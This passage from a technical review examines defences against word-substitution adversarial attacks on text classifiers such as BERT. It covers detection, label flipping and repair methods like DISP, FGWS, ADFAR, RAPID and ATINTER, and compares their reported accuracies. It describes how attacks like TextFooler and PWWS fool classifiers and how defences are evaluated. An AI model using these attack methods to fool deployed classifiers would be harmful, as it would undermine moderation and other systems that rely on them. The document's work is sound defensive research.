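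With the figures above, flipping would give the correct label for 98.0% of successful TextFooler attacks on IMDB, the same share that the detector catches. It would also flip the labels of 4.9% of benign reviews. BERT labels 92.3% of benign reviews correctly, so if false alarms are equally common among its right and wrong labels, the accuracy after flipping is

0.923 × 0.951 + 0.077 × 0.049 = 88.2%.

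The full TextShield pipeline, which rewrites flagged reviews instead of flipping their labels, reaches 88.3% on benign reviews. Flipping may do slightly better than this estimate, because false alarms are probably more common on reviews the classifier is unsure about, which it also mislabels more often.

Failed attacks are a bigger problem. Shen and colleagues trained the detector only on attacks that had succeeded, but their test of the whole pipeline also contains failures. If the detector flags a review that TextFooler altered without changing its label, flipping turns a correct label into a wrong one. They do not report how often the detector flags failed attacks. If q is that share, and the other 72.0% of reviews are all successful attacks, the accuracy of flipping is

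0.720 × 0.980 + 0.280 × (1 − q).

Flipping the labels of flagged reviews would give 97.2% accuracy if the detector flagged failed attacks as rarely as benign reviews, and 71.1% if it flagged them as often as successful attacks. The TextShield pipeline reached 86.5% in this test, so flipping would do better if the detector flagged fewer than about 43% of failed attacks. That is plausible, since Yoo and colleagues found that their detector, RDE, was much worse at recognising failed attacks than successful ones. The estimate is rough because the 72.0% of reviews counted as successful attacks may include some that BERT would have mislabelled anyway.

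Flipping the predicted labels of flagged sentences generally helps only if more than half of those labels are wrong, which may not be true when attacks are rare and most flags are false alarms.

Shen and colleagues compared their corrector with simpler ways of choosing which words to replace, such as picking nouns and verbs or rare words. They did not compare it with flipping the label, which requires no word replacement. The closest test on text is in *The Best Defense is Attack* (Yang and Li, 2023). Its system, RAPID, attacks each flagged text again, using PWWS to change words until the classifier's label changes. When there are only two labels, a successful second attack always produces the other one, so RAPID effectively flips the label.

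RAPID gave the correct label to 99.99% of the attacks it had detected on Amazon reviews, and to between 98.6% and 99.9% on SST-2. Yang and Li present this as evidence that RAPID repairs a text's meaning, but with two labels, flipping the predicted label would achieve the same result without changing a word. They compare RAPID with three other defences but not with flipping. They also show that the classifier represents the repaired texts more like the originals. This is better evidence of repair, although any change that restores the original label would probably have some of the same effect.

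### Finding the right label among several

When a detector correctly flags a successful attack, it rules out only the label the classifier predicted. That leaves three candidates on AG News and nine on Yahoo, which has ten topics. A random choice among them would be right about 33% of the time on AG News and 11% on Yahoo.

The correct label should be easier to find than those odds suggest. Most word-substitution attacks succeed with any wrong label and stop as soon as the predicted label changes, so the correct label probably still has a probability close to the highest. A defender could therefore choose the label with the second-highest probability, which the classifier has already computed.

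RAPID's results suggest that choosing the runner-up could work, although RAPID does not use this rule. The first different label it reached by changing words was correct for 95.9% to 96.8% of the attacks it detected on AG News, and for 92.5% to 96.3% on Yahoo. But the label that is easiest to reach this way need not be the one with the second-highest probability. RAPID's classifier had also trained on adversarial sentences, which may have helped it return to the original label. Yang and Li do not report how often the runner-up was right.

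Researchers have tested similar ideas more directly on images:

- *The Odds are Odd* (2019) adds random noise to an image and measures how each label's score changes relative to that of the predicted label. If another label gains more than a set threshold, the method flags the image and offers the label with the largest excess as the correction.
- *Anomaly Detection of Adversarial Examples using Class-conditional Generative Adversarial Networks* (2021) excludes the label of a flagged image and picks the most likely of the others. It estimates the likelihoods with a second network that has learned what images in each class normally look like.
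- Morimoto and colleagues attack a flagged image again until its label changes, much as RAPID does with text.

The third method restored the correct label for more than 90% of images in tests with seven attacks and three datasets, as long as the original attack had accepted any wrong label. Such an attack tends to leave an image just across the boundary between two labels, where a tiny change can move it back to the correct side. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the fast gradient sign method moved images by an average distance of 1.139 in the original attack and only 0.006 in the second attack.

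Attacking an adversarial example again restored the original label less often when the first attack aimed for a label the classifier ranked lower. When the first attack used the fast gradient sign method on CIFAR-10 images, the second restored 95.7% of the original labels if the target was the classifier's second choice, 27.0% if it was the third and 12.2% if it was the fifth. An attack that keeps its changes as small as possible was easier to undo, with 99.7% of labels restored for the second choice and 87.7% for the fifth. In some failures, the second attack stopped at another label that lay between the wrong label and the correct one. An attacker could also target an unlikely topic in text, although this would probably require changing more words. The high success rates on AG News and Yahoo may not hold against that strategy.

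Dong and colleagues' system runs two classifiers on each text and flags the text if their labels differ or their probabilities are too far apart. When both classifiers give a flagged text the same label, the repair algorithm rules that label out and chooses another by a vote over reworded copies of the text. This helps when the flag is right, but if the flag is a false alarm and the shared label was correct, the algorithm replaces it with a wrong one.

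These false alarms are common. Flagging only texts on which the classifiers disagreed gave average false positive rates of 12% and 8%, depending on which of the two networks the attacks targeted. Comparing the probabilities as well raised the rates to 26% and 21%. The additional false positives are benign texts on which both classifiers agree, so the algorithm rules out their shared label for about 13% to 14% of all benign texts.

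### From a robust detector to a robust classifier

With two labels, a detector that flagged exactly the mislabelled sentences would also solve the classification problem, because flipping the labels of those sentences would correct every error. *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) proves a related result for any number of labels. That result also covers detectors that sometimes flag an altered input whose label is correct.

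Here a detector D is a classifier that can either label an input or reject it. Let X be a benign input with correct label y, and let d measure the distance between inputs. D is robust on X up to distance ε if it meets two conditions:

1. D accepts X and labels it y.
2. For every input X\* with d(X, X\*) ≤ ε, D either rejects X\* or labels it y.

The first condition excludes a detector that simply rejects everything. Tramèr then builds a classifier C that always gives a label:

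1. If D accepts the incoming input X\*, C returns D's label.
2. If D rejects X\*, C searches all inputs within ε/2 of X\* for one that D accepts, and returns the label of that input. If there is none, C guesses.

C is robust up to distance ε/2. To see why, suppose the attacker has moved X by at most ε/2 to produce X\*. If D accepts X\*, its label is correct by the second condition. If D rejects X\*, the search must find something, because X itself is within range and D accepts it. The search may find a different input, X′, but the triangle inequality gives

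d(X, X′) ≤ d(X, X\*) + d(X\*, X′) ≤ ε/2 + ε/2 = ε.

X′ is therefore within ε of X. Since D accepts X′, the second condition guarantees that D labels it y, so C returns the correct label. If D is robust on 80% of inputs up to distance ε, C is robust on at least 80% up to ε/2. Tramèr compares this with error-correcting codes, which can correct half as many errors as they can detect.

The search makes C impractical. In a review of 200 words with ten synonyms for each word, there are about 1.3 billion ways to change exactly three words. The proof is still useful because it turns a claim about detection into a claim about classification, where the best known results are easier to judge. Tramèr applied it to 14 published image detectors, and for 12 of them the reported results implied a classifier far more robust than any known one. One detector's results implied a robust accuracy of 75% at a distance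 where the best classifier reached 30%.

Such a result is suspicious only if unlimited computing time alone does not make robust classification easy. Tramèr gives evidence, but not proof, that it does not. Robust image classifiers seem to need more training data rather than more computing, and C needs no training data beyond what D used. A simpler explanation for the implausible results is that most of the 14 papers tested only fixed attacks, while the theorem requires D to handle every input within distance ε.

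The same applies to TextShield. Its detection figures come from TextFooler alone, so they do not show how it performs against every permitted substitution. Its false positive rate (4.9%), its missed attacks (2.0%) and BERT's ordinary errors (7.7%) add up to 14.6%. If these rates held for every permitted substitution, the detector would be robust on at least 85.4% of IMDB reviews, and Tramèr's construction would give an equally accurate classifier at half the distance.

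The theorem can apply to text only if the distance satisfies the triangle inequality. The number of changed words does, but on its own it allows "good" to become "bad", which changes the correct label. Limiting changes to synonyms prevents this, but "bright" can be a synonym of both "smart" and "sunny", which are not synonyms of each other. The search could therefore go from "smart" through "bright" to "sunny" and reach a text that the detector never had to handle.

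A defender can avoid this by counting each step from one synonym to the next, so that "smart" and "sunny" are two steps apart. A detector that is robust to any ten steps then yields a classifier that is robust to any five. But the detector must also handle chains such as "smart" to "sunny", which ordinary attacks would not use. Alternatively, a defender can sort words into separate clusters and treat all the words in a cluster as synonyms, as Wang and colleagues do in their synonym encoding. Counting changed words then works, because two swaps within a cluster never lead outside it.

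TextShield's definition of an attack instead limits how far each word's embedding may move. The largest such move in a sentence satisfies the triangle inequality if the embedding distance does, which is true of straight-line distance but not of cosine distance, defined as one minus the cosine similarity.

Tramèr also proves the converse, that a classifier robust up to ε/2 yields an inefficient detector robust up to ε. The proof uses an input halfway between the benign and altered versions. If distance is the number of swaps and that number is even, undoing half the swaps gives such an input. If distance is measured between embeddings, there may be no word halfway between two others, so the converse does not always carry over to text.

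### Whether the original label is still correct

Flipping and correction both aim to restore the original label. Restoring it is right only if a reader would still give the altered sentence that label, which attacks try to ensure but cannot guarantee. Shen and colleagues checked a sample of 200 adversarial sentences themselves. They report that the correct label was unchanged for 96.4% of GA's sentences, 95.0% of PWWS's, 94.3% of IGA's and 93.0% of TextFooler's. These percentages cannot be counts out of 200, since 96.4% would be 192.8 sentences. The paper does not state how many people judged each sentence or whether they knew its original label.

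Other studies are much more critical of the attacks, but several of them measure whether the meaning changed, not whether the correct label did. For *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (2020), Morris, Lifland and colleagues asked people to rate whether the changes had preserved the meaning, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). TextFooler's changes averaged 3.28 and GA's 2.70, both well below the 4 that they consider necessary. In one case, TextFooler turned "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" into "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". A reader could fairly call the new version negative, and the classifier's changed label would then be correct.

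Morris and colleagues then tightened TextFooler's similarity limits and added a grammar checker. The average rating for IMDB rose from 3.41 to 4.06, but the attack's success rate against BERT fell from 85.0% to 13.9%. Many of the adversarial sentences used to test detectors would probably not meet the stricter standard.

Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, reach an even harsher conclusion, that between 96% and 99% of successful attacks do not preserve meaning. They showed people single substitutions in a short stretch of text. For TextFooler, only 24% received an average of at least 5 on a seven-point scale, where 5 means "somewhat agree" that the meaning is the same. Hauser and colleagues count an attack as valid only if all its substitutions are valid. If v is the share of valid substitutions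 and p(i) is the probability that an attack changes i words, the share of valid attacks is approximately

Σ p(i) × vⁱ.

With v at 24%, an attack that changes two words is valid 5.8% of the time, and one that changes three words is valid only 1.4% of the time. This calculation assumes the substitutions are independent, which Hauser and colleagues acknowledge is not true. It also counts an attack as invalid if it contains one poor synonym, even if the correct label is unaffected, and this limitation matters more to a defender. For example, TextFooler changed "a grating, emaciated flick" to "a grates, lanky flick", which damages the grammar and meaning but doesn't make the review positive.

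The best evidence on labels comes from *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2023), which surveyed 378 people. Earlier checks were often very small; Jin and colleagues used two judges for each task. The survey's participants labelled film and business reviews as positive or negative, without knowing which had been altered by one of nine attacks. They gave the original label to 88.8% of benign reviews and 71.9% of adversarial ones.

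Some of these disagreements are ordinary mistakes or differences of opinion, since participants also disagreed with 11.2% of the benign labels. If they made such mistakes equally often on adversarial reviews, and s is the share of adversarial reviews whose correct label stayed the same, then

share given the original label = 0.888 × s + 0.112 × (1 − s).

The last column of the table solves this equation for s.

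| Attack | Label unchanged, according to Shen and colleagues | Participants gave the original label | Estimated share unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GA (a faster version in the survey) | 96.4% | 84.2% | 94% |
| IGA | 94.3% | 87.5% | 98% |
| PWWS | 95.0% | 74.8% | 82% |
| TextFooler | 93.0% | 85.9% | 96% |

The survey supports the high figures from Shen and colleagues for three of the four attacks, but its estimate for PWWS is 13 points lower. This might be because PWWS takes synonyms from WordNet without checking whether they suit the context. Attacks that use a language model to propose words can be much worse at preserving the original label. Participants gave that label to 71.1% of BERT-Attack's reviews and 55.4% of BAE's, and the second figure is close to random guessing.

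Two smaller comparisons show that these problems can be avoided, though doing so may be hard. The attack in *A Geometry-Inspired Attack for Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (2020) lowered people's accuracy on IMDB reviews by only 2%. In *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2021), people chose the substitutions themselves. Their sentences were no better than the best algorithms' at sounding natural and preserving sentiment, although people needed far less computation to find them.

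Changed labels also affect how to read a defence's test results, because accuracy under attack and restored accuracy are both measured against the original label. With BERT on IMDB, TextShield returned the original label for 88.6% of reviews attacked with PWWS. If the correct label had changed for 18% of those reviews, as the survey estimate suggests, at least 6.6% of the attacked reviews received a label that was scored as correct but that a careful reader would reject. The survey used a different classifier and included shorter reviews, so the true figure could be higher or lower.

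Having people check flagged reviews does not always recover the original label either. Dyrmishi and colleagues found that participants recognised 60.3% of adversarial reviews as altered by a computer, so a person checking a review would often notice that something was wrong. But if the attack replaced the words that expressed the opinion, that person may be unable to tell what the opinion was.

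## Repairing sentences by recovery, frequency, randomisation and rewriting

Shen and colleagues write that earlier detection methods could not label adversarial sentences correctly, a gap TextShield fills with a corrector. This is true of WDR, which only flags sentences, but not of DISP (2019) or FGWS (2020), whose papers report how accurately a classifier labels attacked sentences after repair. ADFAR (2021) has the same overall design as TextShield, with a detector that checks every sentence and a repair step for the flagged ones. The voting method RS&V also offers a replacement label.

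Shen and colleagues cite the ADFAR paper only in a list of defences, and they do not compare TextShield with ADFAR or DISP. Repair was already a recognised type of defence by then. The survey *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses for Social Network Text Processing Applications* (2021) has a section on the recovery of perturbations, which describes DISP. TextShield is therefore less novel than Shen and colleagues suggest, and its novelty is mainly in using saliency to choose which words to replace.

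### Recovering words from their context

Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Discriminate Perturbations for Blocking Adversarial Attacks in Text Classification*, introduced DISP. It leaves the victim classifier unchanged and repairs a text in three steps:

1. A discriminator, built on BERT, decides for each token whether an attacker has altered it.
2. For each suspect token, an embedding estimator, also built on BERT, reads the two tokens on either side with a mask in the middle. It predicts the embedding of the word that belongs there, a list of 300 numbers.
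3. A nearest-neighbour search finds the word whose embedding is closest to the prediction, and DISP puts that word into the text.

The estimator learns by minimising the squared distance between its prediction and the embedding of the real word. Zhou and colleagues chose this over a model that predicts the exact word because they assumed any word of similar meaning would be enough for the classifier.

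Zhou and colleagues tested DISP on five kinds of alteration: three change characters, one swaps in a random word, and one swaps in one of the ten nearest words in an embedding space. For each test sentence, they made 50 altered versions at random and kept one that changed BERT's label. If none did, they kept the one that left BERT least confident. The table shows accuracy on SST-2, where BERT scored 92.3% without an attack. For the last column, they used the discriminator to pick the suspect tokens but restored the original words themselves.

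| Alteration | BERT alone | DISP | Suspect tokens restored perfectly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random word | 53.9% | 77.7% | 79.7% |
| Nearby word | 65.6% | 77.8% | 79.2% |
| Average of all five | 63.5% | 80.8% | 84.3% |

The average overstates how well DISP defends against word substitution, because three of the five alterations are misspellings, which are easier to repair. When the attack substitutes nearby words, accuracy after repair is still 14.5 points lower than without an attack. Perfect replacements would recover only 1.4 of those points. The other 13.1 are mostly due to missed alterations, since the discriminator found only 55% of the altered words. Better detection would therefore help DISP far more than better guesses at the original words.

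On IMDB, the discriminator found only 21% of the nearby-word swaps, and about four in five of the tokens it flagged were unaltered. DISP still raised accuracy from 86.2% to 93.5%, close to the 94.3% that BERT reached without an attack. If each attack changed a single word, as in the paper's illustrations, DISP must have restored most of the labels without replacing the altered word. Changing a few other words was probably enough to reverse the wrong label, which is the effect that RS&V relies on.

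Those illustrations also show how crude the attacks were. One attack replaces "best" with a nearby word, turning "Old-form moviemaking at its best" into "Old-form moviemaking at its way". "Way" is hardly a near-synonym of "best", and a reader might no longer know what the reviewer thought.

The estimator does not use the suspect word, so it can lose the opinion the word expressed. One negative review reads "My reaction in a word:" followed by a misspelling of "disappointment". DISP replaced the misspelling with "that", and BERT labelled the result positive. A positive review called a film "a painfully funny ode to bad behavior", with three of the words misspelt. DISP restored "painfully" but changed "funny" to "silly" and "bad" to "one", and BERT labelled the result negative. "Silly" fits the sentence and is related to "funny", but it turns praise into criticism, so a word of similar meaning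 is not good enough here.

An ordinary spelling corrector would probably have repaired both reviews. Running one before DISP raised the average on SST-2 from 80.8% to 85.0% but lowered the average on IMDB from 93.1% to 90.9%, partly because the corrector changed words that were already correct.

DISP transfers well between collections of reviews. When Zhou and colleagues trained it on IMDB and used it to defend a classifier for SST-2, average accuracy was 80.1%, almost the same as after training on SST-2 itself. They also tested DISP on a task in which BERT decides whether a sentence is acceptable English. A single alteration cut accuracy from 85.2% to 12.1%, and DISP raised it to 55.0%. But a random word can make an acceptable sentence unacceptable, so many of BERT's supposed errors may have been correct judgements of the altered sentence.

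### Replacing rare words with frequent ones

FGWS, which replaces rare words with more frequent synonyms or neighbours, works from the opposite evidence. DISP hides the suspect word and reads its context, while FGWS looks up the suspect word and ignores the context. Mozes and colleagues show both repairs of the sentence about a romantic comedy that PWWS had attacked:

| Version | Text | RoBERTa's label |
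|---|---|---|
| Benign | a smart sweet and playful romantic comedy | positive, 99.9% |
| After PWWS | a impertinent odoriferous and playful romantic comedy | negative, 56.3% |
| Repaired by DISP | the little odoriferous and playful romantic comedy | positive, 79.3% |
| Repaired by FGWS | a smart sweet and playful romantic comedy | positive, 99.9% |

DISP missed "odoriferous", replaced "impertinent" with the neutral "little" and changed an article the attacker had not touched. RoBERTa still returned to the correct label. FGWS recovered the exact sentence because "smart" and "sweet" were the most frequent candidates for the two rare words. It will not always recover the original, since the most frequent synonym of a rare word may not be the one the attacker removed.

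The next table gives restored accuracy for the two methods with RoBERTa. Before the attacks, RoBERTa's accuracy was 93.4% on IMDB and 94.9% on SST-2. Prioritized is the simple attack that Mozes and colleagues used to tune FGWS.

| Dataset | Attack | No repair | DISP | FGWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | Prioritized | 41.5% | 81.0% | 85.9% |
| IMDB | GA | 47.7% | 74.1% | 80.6% |
| IMDB | PWWS | 41.0% | 68.7% | 75.4% |
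| SST-2 | Prioritized | 68.9% | 80.8% | 84.8% |
| SST-2 | GA | 40.8% | 60.1% | 61.7% |
| SST-2 | PWWS | 57.4% | 71.0% | 78.2% |

FGWS outperformed DISP in every test, although it needs no neural network of its own. It still recovered only about two thirds of the accuracy lost to PWWS on IMDB, and 39% of that lost to GA on SST-2.

The choice of frequent words is important. Mozes and colleagues compared FGWS with a naive version that replaces only words missing from the training data, using a randomly chosen related word. After PWWS had reduced a convolutional network's accuracy on IMDB to 10.2%, the naive version raised it to 27.4% and FGWS raised it to 70.2%.

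These figures measure repair without detection, because Mozes and colleagues transformed every attacked text, whether or not FGWS flagged it. A service could also transform every text it receives, but FGWS would slightly reduce its accuracy on benign text. Repairing only flagged texts would avoid some of that loss but leave undetected attacks unrepaired.

Shen and colleagues call FGWS "detection-only" and test it with TextShield's corrector instead of its own repair. Compared with the figures from Mozes and colleagues, the results are mixed. Under PWWS on IMDB, the convolutional network scored 68.0% with TextShield's corrector and 70.2% with FGWS's own repair, while an LSTM scored 71.1% with the corrector and 57.1% with the repair. The comparison is rough because the two papers trained their own classifiers and ran their own attacks. A fair test would have run both correctors on the same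 attacked sentences.

### Random synonyms for flagged sentences

Bao, Wang and Zhao (2021), in *Defending Pre-trained Language Models from Adversarial Word Substitution Without Performance Sacrifice*, combined frequent synonyms with randomness. Their system, ADFAR, adds a second output to the victim classifier, which decides whether the whole sentence is adversarial. An unflagged sentence keeps its first label. A flagged one goes through these steps:

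1. ADFAR selects the rare words, then adds other words at random until it has chosen 30% of the sentence. It leaves out function words such as "the".
2. For each selected word, it finds the 20 closest synonyms in counter-fitted embeddings and keeps the ten most frequent.
3. It replaces the word with one of those ten at random.
4. The same classifier labels the new sentence, and ADFAR returns that label.

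The paper's pseudocode chooses randomly from all 20 synonyms, so the frequency filter in step 2 would have no effect. The paper's text suggests that this is a mistake.

The new sentences can be clumsy, such as one in the paper that begins "A small essence of a film that challenge ranking". ADFAR prepares the classifier for such text by retraining it on benign sentences, adversarial sentences from TextFooler, and randomised copies of both. It therefore combines detection and repair with adversarial training, and suits only a defender who can retrain the classifier.

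Under the TextFooler attack, ADFAR raised BERT's accuracy on IMDB from 12.4% to 89.2%, while DISP reached 82.0%. On benign reviews, ADFAR's accuracy was 92.8%, compared with 92.4% for plain BERT. ADFAR also performed well against attacks it had not trained on. On MR, a set of short film reviews, it raised accuracy from 34.2% to 74.2% under PWWS and from 21.3% to 70.4% under GA.

Bao and colleagues then added the parts of ADFAR one at a time to see what each contributes. The table shows accuracy on benign sentences and under attack by TextFooler.

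| System | MR, benign | MR, attacked | SST-2, benign | SST-2, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 86.2% | 16.9% | 93.1% | 39.8% |
| With adversarial training | 85.6% | 34.6% | 92.6% | 48.8% |
| With randomisation of every sentence as well | 85.0% | 72.8% | 90.6% | 82.6% |
| With the detector as well | 86.6% | 66.0% | 92.3% | 73.8% |

Randomisation provides most of the protection, and the detector reduces it. On SST-2, the detector adds 1.7 points of accuracy on benign sentences but costs 8.8 points under attack, because ADFAR no longer randomises the attacks it misses. If a share a of incoming sentences is adversarial, the detector improves overall accuracy when

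1.7 × (1 − a) > 8.8 × a,

which means when a is below about 16%. On MR the limit is about 19%. Most services receive a much smaller share of attacks, so the detector would usually be worth having, but only for the sake of the benign sentences.

The detector also keeps ADFAR fast. Bao and colleagues measured an average of 18.1 milliseconds for a sentence from MR, 115% of the time BERT alone takes. DISP took 247% because it runs two extra networks. ADFAR runs the classifier twice on each flagged sentence, so the 115% is consistent with flagging about one sentence in seven during the test. ADFAR would take about twice as long as BERT during a sustained attack.

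Some of the protection may come from randomness rather than repair. TextFooler appears to have queried the defended system during these tests, and Bao and colleagues write that they chose the amount of randomness partly to "perplex" the attack. An attack that ranks words by small changes in probability has trouble when the probabilities also vary at random. Mozes and colleagues attacked the undefended classifier first and repaired the sentences afterwards, so their figures measure repair more directly.

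### A vote among reworded versions

Dong and colleagues described their system in 2022 as the first to repair adversarial texts, but DISP, FGWS, RS&V and ADFAR had already done so. Its main contribution is a statistical rule for deciding when a repair is reliable. The system produces reworded versions of a flagged text until the evidence for one label is strong enough.

The system in "Detecting Adversarial Sentences in Text Classification and Correcting the Predictions" can reword a text in three ways. It can replace up to four random words with synonyms, replace the words that contribute most to the disagreement between its two classifiers, or translate the text into another language and back. For example, "a delightful childish trifle that can bring laughter and a smile" returned from Hungarian as "A delightful childish little thing that can bring laughter and smiles". The system discards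 any version that its detector flags and counts the labels of the rest.

To judge a label c, it uses a sequential probability ratio test. Suppose z of the k versions so far have label c. The test computes

R = [p₁ᶻ (1 − p₁)ᵏ⁻ᶻ] / [p₀ᶻ (1 − p₀)ᵏ⁻ᶻ],

where p₀ and p₁ are a high and a low value for the share of versions with label c. In the paper's worked example they are 0.95 and 0.65, and both permitted error rates are 0.001. The test accepts c when the logarithm of R falls to −6.9 and rejects it when the logarithm rises to 6.9.

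With these settings, each vote for c lowers the logarithm by 0.38 and each vote against raises it by 1.95, so one vote against cancels about five votes for. If all the votes are for c, 19 are enough to accept it. If fewer than about 84% are for c, the logarithm tends to rise, and the test will probably reject c in the end.

The system can take much longer when the vote is mixed. An attack had changed the headline "US city moves to stop Monkey Parking" to "States city turns to stop Monkey Parking", which changed its classification from business to science and technology. The system accepted "business" only on its 627th attempt, counting discarded versions. With the fastest rewording method, repairs took about one second on average.

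Dong and colleagues report that the system repaired about 80% of adversarial texts. It did worse when the attack targeted a third classifier instead of one of the pair. In that test, on news items on four topics, the detector still caught 89% of the attacks, but repair accuracy averaged only 56%. The error rates in the statistical test limit mistakes in counting votes, but they do not protect against a rewording that most often receives the wrong label.

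### Attacking the sentence again

Yang and Li's RAPID (reactive perturbation defocusing) repairs a flagged text by attacking it again. It tries to add harmless changes that outweigh the attacker's changes, rather than finding and undoing them. In the paper's example, an attacker had replaced "exploration" with "investigation". RAPID keeps "investigation" and introduces the word "interesting", and the classifier then predicts the correct label again.

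RAPID's detector is part of the classifier, as in ADFAR. Yang and Li trained the shared network on benign texts and on both successful and failed attacks by BAE, PWWS and TextFooler. For each flagged text, RAPID makes three repaired versions, compares the network's internal representations of them, and returns the label of the version most similar to the other two. Without this last step, the share of detected attacks that RAPID repaired usually fell by one to four points.

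The next table shows accuracy with BERT under the PWWS attack, and its second column gives accuracy before the attack. Yang and Li ran all four defences themselves.

| Dataset | Before attack | No repair | DISP | FGWS | RS&V | RAPID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 94.3% | 32.1% | 68.2% | 71.8% | 83.8% | 92.4% |
| Yahoo | 76.5% | 5.7% | 50.2% | 53.3% | 57.2% | 69.4% |
| SST-2 | 91.7% | 23.4% | 35.3% | 39.2% | 38.5% | 89.9% |
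| Amazon | 94.2% | 15.6% | 59.8% | 60.3% | 46.2% | 94.4% |

RAPID had a large lead, especially on the two datasets with two labels. On those, RAPID in effect flips the label, which gives it an advantage over DISP and FGWS because they can change words without changing the label. RAPID was also trained on PWWS, the attack used in this test, and used PWWS for its repairs.

The second attack does not seem to account for the whole result. On AG News, RAPID detected 90.1% of the attacks and repaired 95.9% of those. If the missed attacks kept their wrong labels, accuracy would rise to

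32.1% + 62.2% × 0.901 × 0.959 = 85.8%,

where 62.2% is the accuracy that the attack had removed. The reported figure is 92.4%. Perhaps the retrained classifier labels some of the missed attacks correctly. The detection rate may also include failed attacks, which are harder to detect and need no repair.

RAPID was much weaker against CLARE, an attack that uses a masked language model to make changes that fit the context. It detected only 60% to 65% of CLARE's texts. Repair raised accuracy on SST-2 from 2.6% to 65.3%, compared with nearly 90% after repair under PWWS. Yang and Li suggest training the detector on CLARE as well, but that would help only against attacks the defender already knows.

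They also acknowledge that RAPID makes further changes to a text and could shift its meaning. This does little harm if the system needs only a label and discards the repaired text, but it would matter to a platform that published the repaired version or a service that translated it.

### Rewriting the whole text

A rewriter can learn to undo an attack directly. *Don't Retrain, Just Rewrite* (Gupta, Blum and colleagues, 2023) introduced ATINTER, which has no separate detector and sends every text through T5, a language model that generates a new text from its input. The victim classifier then labels the rewritten text.

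The training examples come from TextFooler, which alters a benign text x in several steps to produce x₁, x₂, …, xₖ. The rewriter T learns to return the original from every stage and to leave benign text alone:

T(xᵢ) = x for every i, and T(x) = x.

Gupta and colleagues include the intermediate stages because each change lowers the probability of the correct label, even if the label has not yet flipped. Under the second rule, the rewriter also acts partly as a detector, since it has to distinguish texts that need repair from those that don't.

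In one example, an attack changed "trade" to "barter" in a news headline about bushmeat, and a BERT classifier wrongly labelled the item as business. ATINTER changed "barter" back to "trade", although this version was trained only on SST-2 film reviews. The table gives BERT's accuracy without and with ATINTER, using a separate rewriter trained for each dataset.

| Dataset | Benign | TextFooler | PWWS | BAE |
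|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 92.4%, 92.0% | 4.8%, 24.0% | 13.4%, 22.9% | 33.9%, 34.2% |
| MR | 84.2%, 84.3% | 10.7%, 21.1% | 18.7%, 26.4% | 38.4%, 38.6% |
| AG News | 94.9%, 94.7% | 18.2%, 73.0% | 43.2%, 63.9% | 84.8%, 87.3% |

ATINTER hardly affects benign text, but most attacks on short reviews still succeed against it. It does much better on AG News, where longer texts give the rewriter more context. Its gains against BAE are small, probably because the rewriter was trained to reverse TextFooler's word swaps, which differ from BAE's.

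The test was also harder than those for DISP and FGWS because the attacks could query the rewriter and the classifier as a single system, without limit. They could therefore keep searching until they found a text that still fooled the classifier after rewriting.

ATINTER needs no access to the victim classifier's internals. The version trained to protect BERT on SST-2 raised RoBERTa's accuracy under TextFooler from 5.0% to 25.1%. On AG News, it raised BERT's accuracy from 18.2% to 30.8%, but a rewriter trained on AG News reached 73.0%. On MR, however, the SST-2 version reached 29.3%, compared with 21.1% for the version trained on MR. Gupta and colleagues attribute this to the amount of training data, since SST-2 has 67,000 examples and MR has about 10,000.

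Larger rewriters work better, but even the largest tested left more than half of the attacked sentences with a wrong label. Across five attacks on SST-2, undefended BERT had a mean accuracy of 20.4%. A rewriter with 60 million parameters raised it to 21.9%, one with 220 million to 29.4%, and one with 3 billion to 45.9%. Gupta and colleagues used the version with 220 million parameters in their other tests. It took 95 milliseconds per text, compared with 22 for SHIELD, a defence that changes the classifier rather than the text.

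A rewriter can also learn from text unrelated to the classifier's task. Gupta and colleagues took 100,000 sentences from Wikipedia, replaced 15% of the words with neighbours from an embedding space, and trained T5 to restore the originals. This preparation raised accuracy under attack by more than 2.5 points.

Text purification takes this idea further and needs no examples of attacks. A typical version hides some of the words at random, lets a masked language model such as BERT fill the gaps, and combines the classifier's predictions for several versions of the text produced this way. Yang and Li list a 2022 paper of this kind, *Rebuild and Ensemble*. The method does not have to find the altered words if it hides enough of them in enough versions. But it also hides unaltered words, and the language model can fill a gap with a word that fits the grammar but reverses the opinion, much as DISP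 did with "silly".

A large language model can attempt the same job if instructed to rewrite a text in plain, common words. Unlike DISP's estimator, it receives the suspect word as well as the whole context, so it has more evidence of what the writer meant. The results for larger versions of T5 suggest that size may help. However, those models were trained on thousands of TextFooler's changes, and a model that only follows an instruction might leave a misleading word in place because it looks acceptable.

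Machine translation is another way to rewrite a text. A Chinese-language defence from 2020, also called TextShield but unrelated to Shen and colleagues' system, detects toxic posts and combines machine translation with multimodal embeddings, which represent text in more than one way. According to its abstract, it works with any Chinese text classifier without retraining and greatly reduces the success of attacks, including adaptive ones.

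### Retests by competing researchers

Several of these methods did much worse when other researchers tested them. The attacks varied in strength, so the fairest way to compare the repairs is by the share of lost accuracy each one recovered.

| Method and test on SST-2 | Result from | After attack | After repair | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DISP, PWWS | Mozes and colleagues | 57.4% | 71.0% | 36% |
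| DISP, PWWS | Yang and Li | 23.4% | 35.3% | 18% |
| FGWS, PWWS | Mozes and colleagues | 57.4% | 78.2% | 55% |
| FGWS, PWWS | Yang and Li | 23.4% | 39.2% | 23% |
| ADFAR, TextFooler | Bao and colleagues | 39.8% | 75.6% | 67% |
| ADFAR, TextFooler | Gupta and colleagues | 4.8% | 19.5% | 17% |

Different classifiers may explain some of the drop for DISP and FGWS. Mozes and colleagues used RoBERTa, while Yang and Li used BERT and newer versions of the attacks. Classifiers cannot explain the drop for ADFAR, since both teams defended BERT. TextFooler was far more effective in the later test even without a defence, so the two teams must have given it different limits or sentences. Gupta and colleagues tested on the validation set and allowed unlimited queries.

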